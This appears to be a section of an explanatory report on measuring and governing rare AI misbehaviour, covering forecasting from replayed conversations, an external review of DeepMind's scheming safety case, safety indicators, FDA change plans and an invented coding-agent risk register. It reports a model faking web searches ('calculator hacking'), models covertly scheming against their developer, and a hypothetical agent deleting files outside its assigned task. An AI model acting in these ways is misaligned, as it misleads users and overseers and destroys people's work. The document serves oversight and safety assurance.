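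- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, raise the severity threshold in stages. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, 10% of those reach the next and 10% of those reach the last, the probability is 1 in 1,000.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. They warn that their figures apply to an artificial set of prompts, not to deployment. The same caution applies to all three methods, because efficient sampling cannot make the prompts more realistic.

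### Checking a forecast against real use

Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's misbehaviour by testing it on past ChatGPT conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

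Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming no change since the previous model, an assumption that was hard to beat because many of the rates barely changed.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce.

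Simulation is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing one. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. Misbehaviour at that rate would occur about 3,000 times a day in a model used 100 million times a day.

Field data can then correct the forecast. In Littlewood and Strigini's method, an engineer treats the initial belief as equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *b* uses. After *x* failures in *t* real uses, the expected rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). Suppose OpenAI had given its calculator-hacking forecast the weight of 100,000 conversations. If 35 cases then occurred in 100,000 real conversations, the estimate would be about 18 per 100,000. After a million real conversations with cases at the same rate, it would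 be about 32 per 100,000.

The formula can give too much weight to a bad forecast. When the real rate is 21 times the prediction, the developer should find out why and discard the forecast rather than average it with the data. Evidence about an old model may also no longer apply to a new one. The old rate is a sensible starting point, but the developer should give it little weight until new data arrive.

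### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case combines such estimates with arguments about why they are good enough. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Google DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them.

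*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the safety case's main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They drew their own diagram of a deployed system with 11 components, of which DeepMind's tests covered only the model. This matters because stored notes could give a model knowledge of its surroundings that it lacked in a short test.

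DeepMind listed several possible weaknesses in its own argument and still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the residual risk from those weaknesses or explain why that risk was acceptable. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as more than $1 billion in losses.

DeepMind extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months, without tying this limit to anything measurable. Developers want models that plan well and understand their situation, so DeepMind would be working during those months to add abilities that could undermine the case. The review took three months. If it had started on the day of publication, the case would have had about a month left when the review ended.

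The reviewers also challenged a central premise, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, but if a harmful change can get through by accident, a model may not need exceptional stealth to get one through on purpose.

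The review has limits. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve a release or had published it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for releases. Some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the review method, so the team's praise for the method carries somewhat less weight. The published argument still has gaps, but the reviewers considered it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

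### Keeping a safety case valid

Barrett and colleagues want every AI safety case to state which changes to the model version, setting or model's abilities would make it invalid. They also ask for re-evaluation triggers, such as a model update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. Reports of odd behaviour and near misses should feed back into the hazard log. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that merely confirms a decision.

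Version limits are difficult for companies that build on someone else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may change the model without notice, so the company can no longer assume that it is running the system it assessed. A contract that fixes the version would help. Running the same short set of tests every day would also help, because a sudden change in the results could reveal an unannounced update.

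They propose a "continuous evolution" pattern, a reusable safety-case outline for systems that are constantly updated and redeployed. The pattern is part of a wider scheme that links safety claims to live measurements. One tool would revise the case after each round of design or testing, another would let an outside body check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace what changed. Automatic revision is useful for updating evidence, but it should not renew a risk acceptance. If new results weaken a claim, a person still has to decide whether to keep the system running.

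The developer needs a measurement tied to each claim, and a limit set in advance, to know when the claim has weakened. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls the two together a safety performance indicator. The table gives invented indicators for a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run software with little supervision.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Limit that forces a review |
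|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files outside its task in about 1 in 10,000 sessions | Such deletions in a random weekly sample of 20,000 sessions | 6 or more |
| Backups restore 95% of deleted files | Monthly drill with 200 deletions | More than 16 failures |
| Tests resemble real use | Share of test sessions that a detector identifies as tests | More than twice the share in real sessions |

The limit of six deletions is a compromise. At the claimed rate, the sample would contain two on average, and six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the real rate quadrupled, the sample would reach the limit in about 81% of weeks. A limit of three would detect more real increases, but it would also trigger a review about one week in three when nothing had changed, and staff would soon stop taking the limit seriously.

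### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a way to review changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews as part of the device application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

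In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The manufacturer then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it each year on scans from more hospitals. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a set of scans that were not used to develop it, and to do no worse than the old version for any age group. If the new version finds only 94%, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new application.

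Everyone agrees on the pass mark before seeing the results, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. The plan also makes the limits of a safety case clear by separating changes the existing argument covers from changes that need a new argument.

The scheme works only for foreseeable changes. It also depends on good records of past changes, so it probably would not have helped with BD's alarm fix for the Alaris pump.

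Advance approval is harder still for general-purpose models, because retraining can change behaviour the plan doesn't cover. A developer could use it for narrow changes, such as a stricter filter or fewer permissions, but a newly trained model should need a new approval decision.

### A register entry for a coding agent

Suppose the coding agent sometimes deletes files that its user told it to leave alone. Before release, the developer replays 50,000 sessions from the previous version in a simulated environment and compares the files before and after. Such a simulation is feasible. When Williams and colleagues simulated coding sessions at OpenAI, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The developer finds five wrongful deletions and fills in the entry below.

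| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AGENT-0147 |
| Description | Agent deletes files outside the folder it was assigned |
| Conditions | Mostly long sessions in which the disk is nearly full |
| Affected version | Agent 4.2 only; earlier versions have their own entries |
| Cause | Unknown; engineers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly |
| Ratings | Effect 2, confidence 4 (Red Flag); effect 3 if the agent can reach live databases |
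| Rate | 5 in 50,000 simulated sessions, or 1 in 10,000; 95% upper limit 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Exposure | 200,000 sessions a day |
| Expected events | 20 deletions a day, and up to 42 |
| Mitigations | Automatic backup, which restored 190 of 200 files in a drill; no access to live databases |
| Residual risk | About 1 permanent loss a day |
| Owner | The engineer who leads agent safety, by name |
| Acceptance | Signed by the head of the product, by name, on 7 December 2026, for supervised coding only |
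| Re-evaluation triggers | 6 deletions in a weekly sample; more than 16 failures in a backup drill; any loss in a live system; new tools or permissions; a similar report from another developer |
| Expiry | 7 March 2027, or the release of the next version if sooner |
| Condition for closure | 300,000 clean sessions in ordinary use after a fix |

The calculation has the same form as the FAA's estimate of fleet risk. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives 20 deletions a day. Backups fail to restore 5% of them, which leaves about one permanent loss a day. The drill was small, so the true share that backups fail to restore could be as high as 8.5%. Using the upper limits for both the number of deletions and this share gives between three and four permanent losses a day.

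Over the 90 days, the head of the product would therefore be accepting about 90 permanent losses, and possibly more than 300. That total is easier to judge than "1 in 10,000". It might be tolerable if the losses are mostly a few hours of a programmer's work, but not if they include medical records, so the head of the product accepts the risk only outside live systems. If a loss in a live system caused serious harm, the developer might have a legal duty to report it within days.

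The weekly sample comes only from customers who let the developer inspect their sessions. Banks and hospitals may refuse, and their files may be the ones that matter most, so the developer should also follow up every complaint from customers outside the sample.

Engineers would need about 30,000 clean sessions to show that a fix had any effect. The developer wants evidence of a tenfold improvement, so the register sets the requirement at 300,000. Collecting that many at 20,000 sessions a week takes 15 weeks, about two weeks longer than the risk acceptance lasts. Even if engineers installed a perfect fix on the first day, someone would have to sign the acceptance again in March, unless more customers agreed to the checks.
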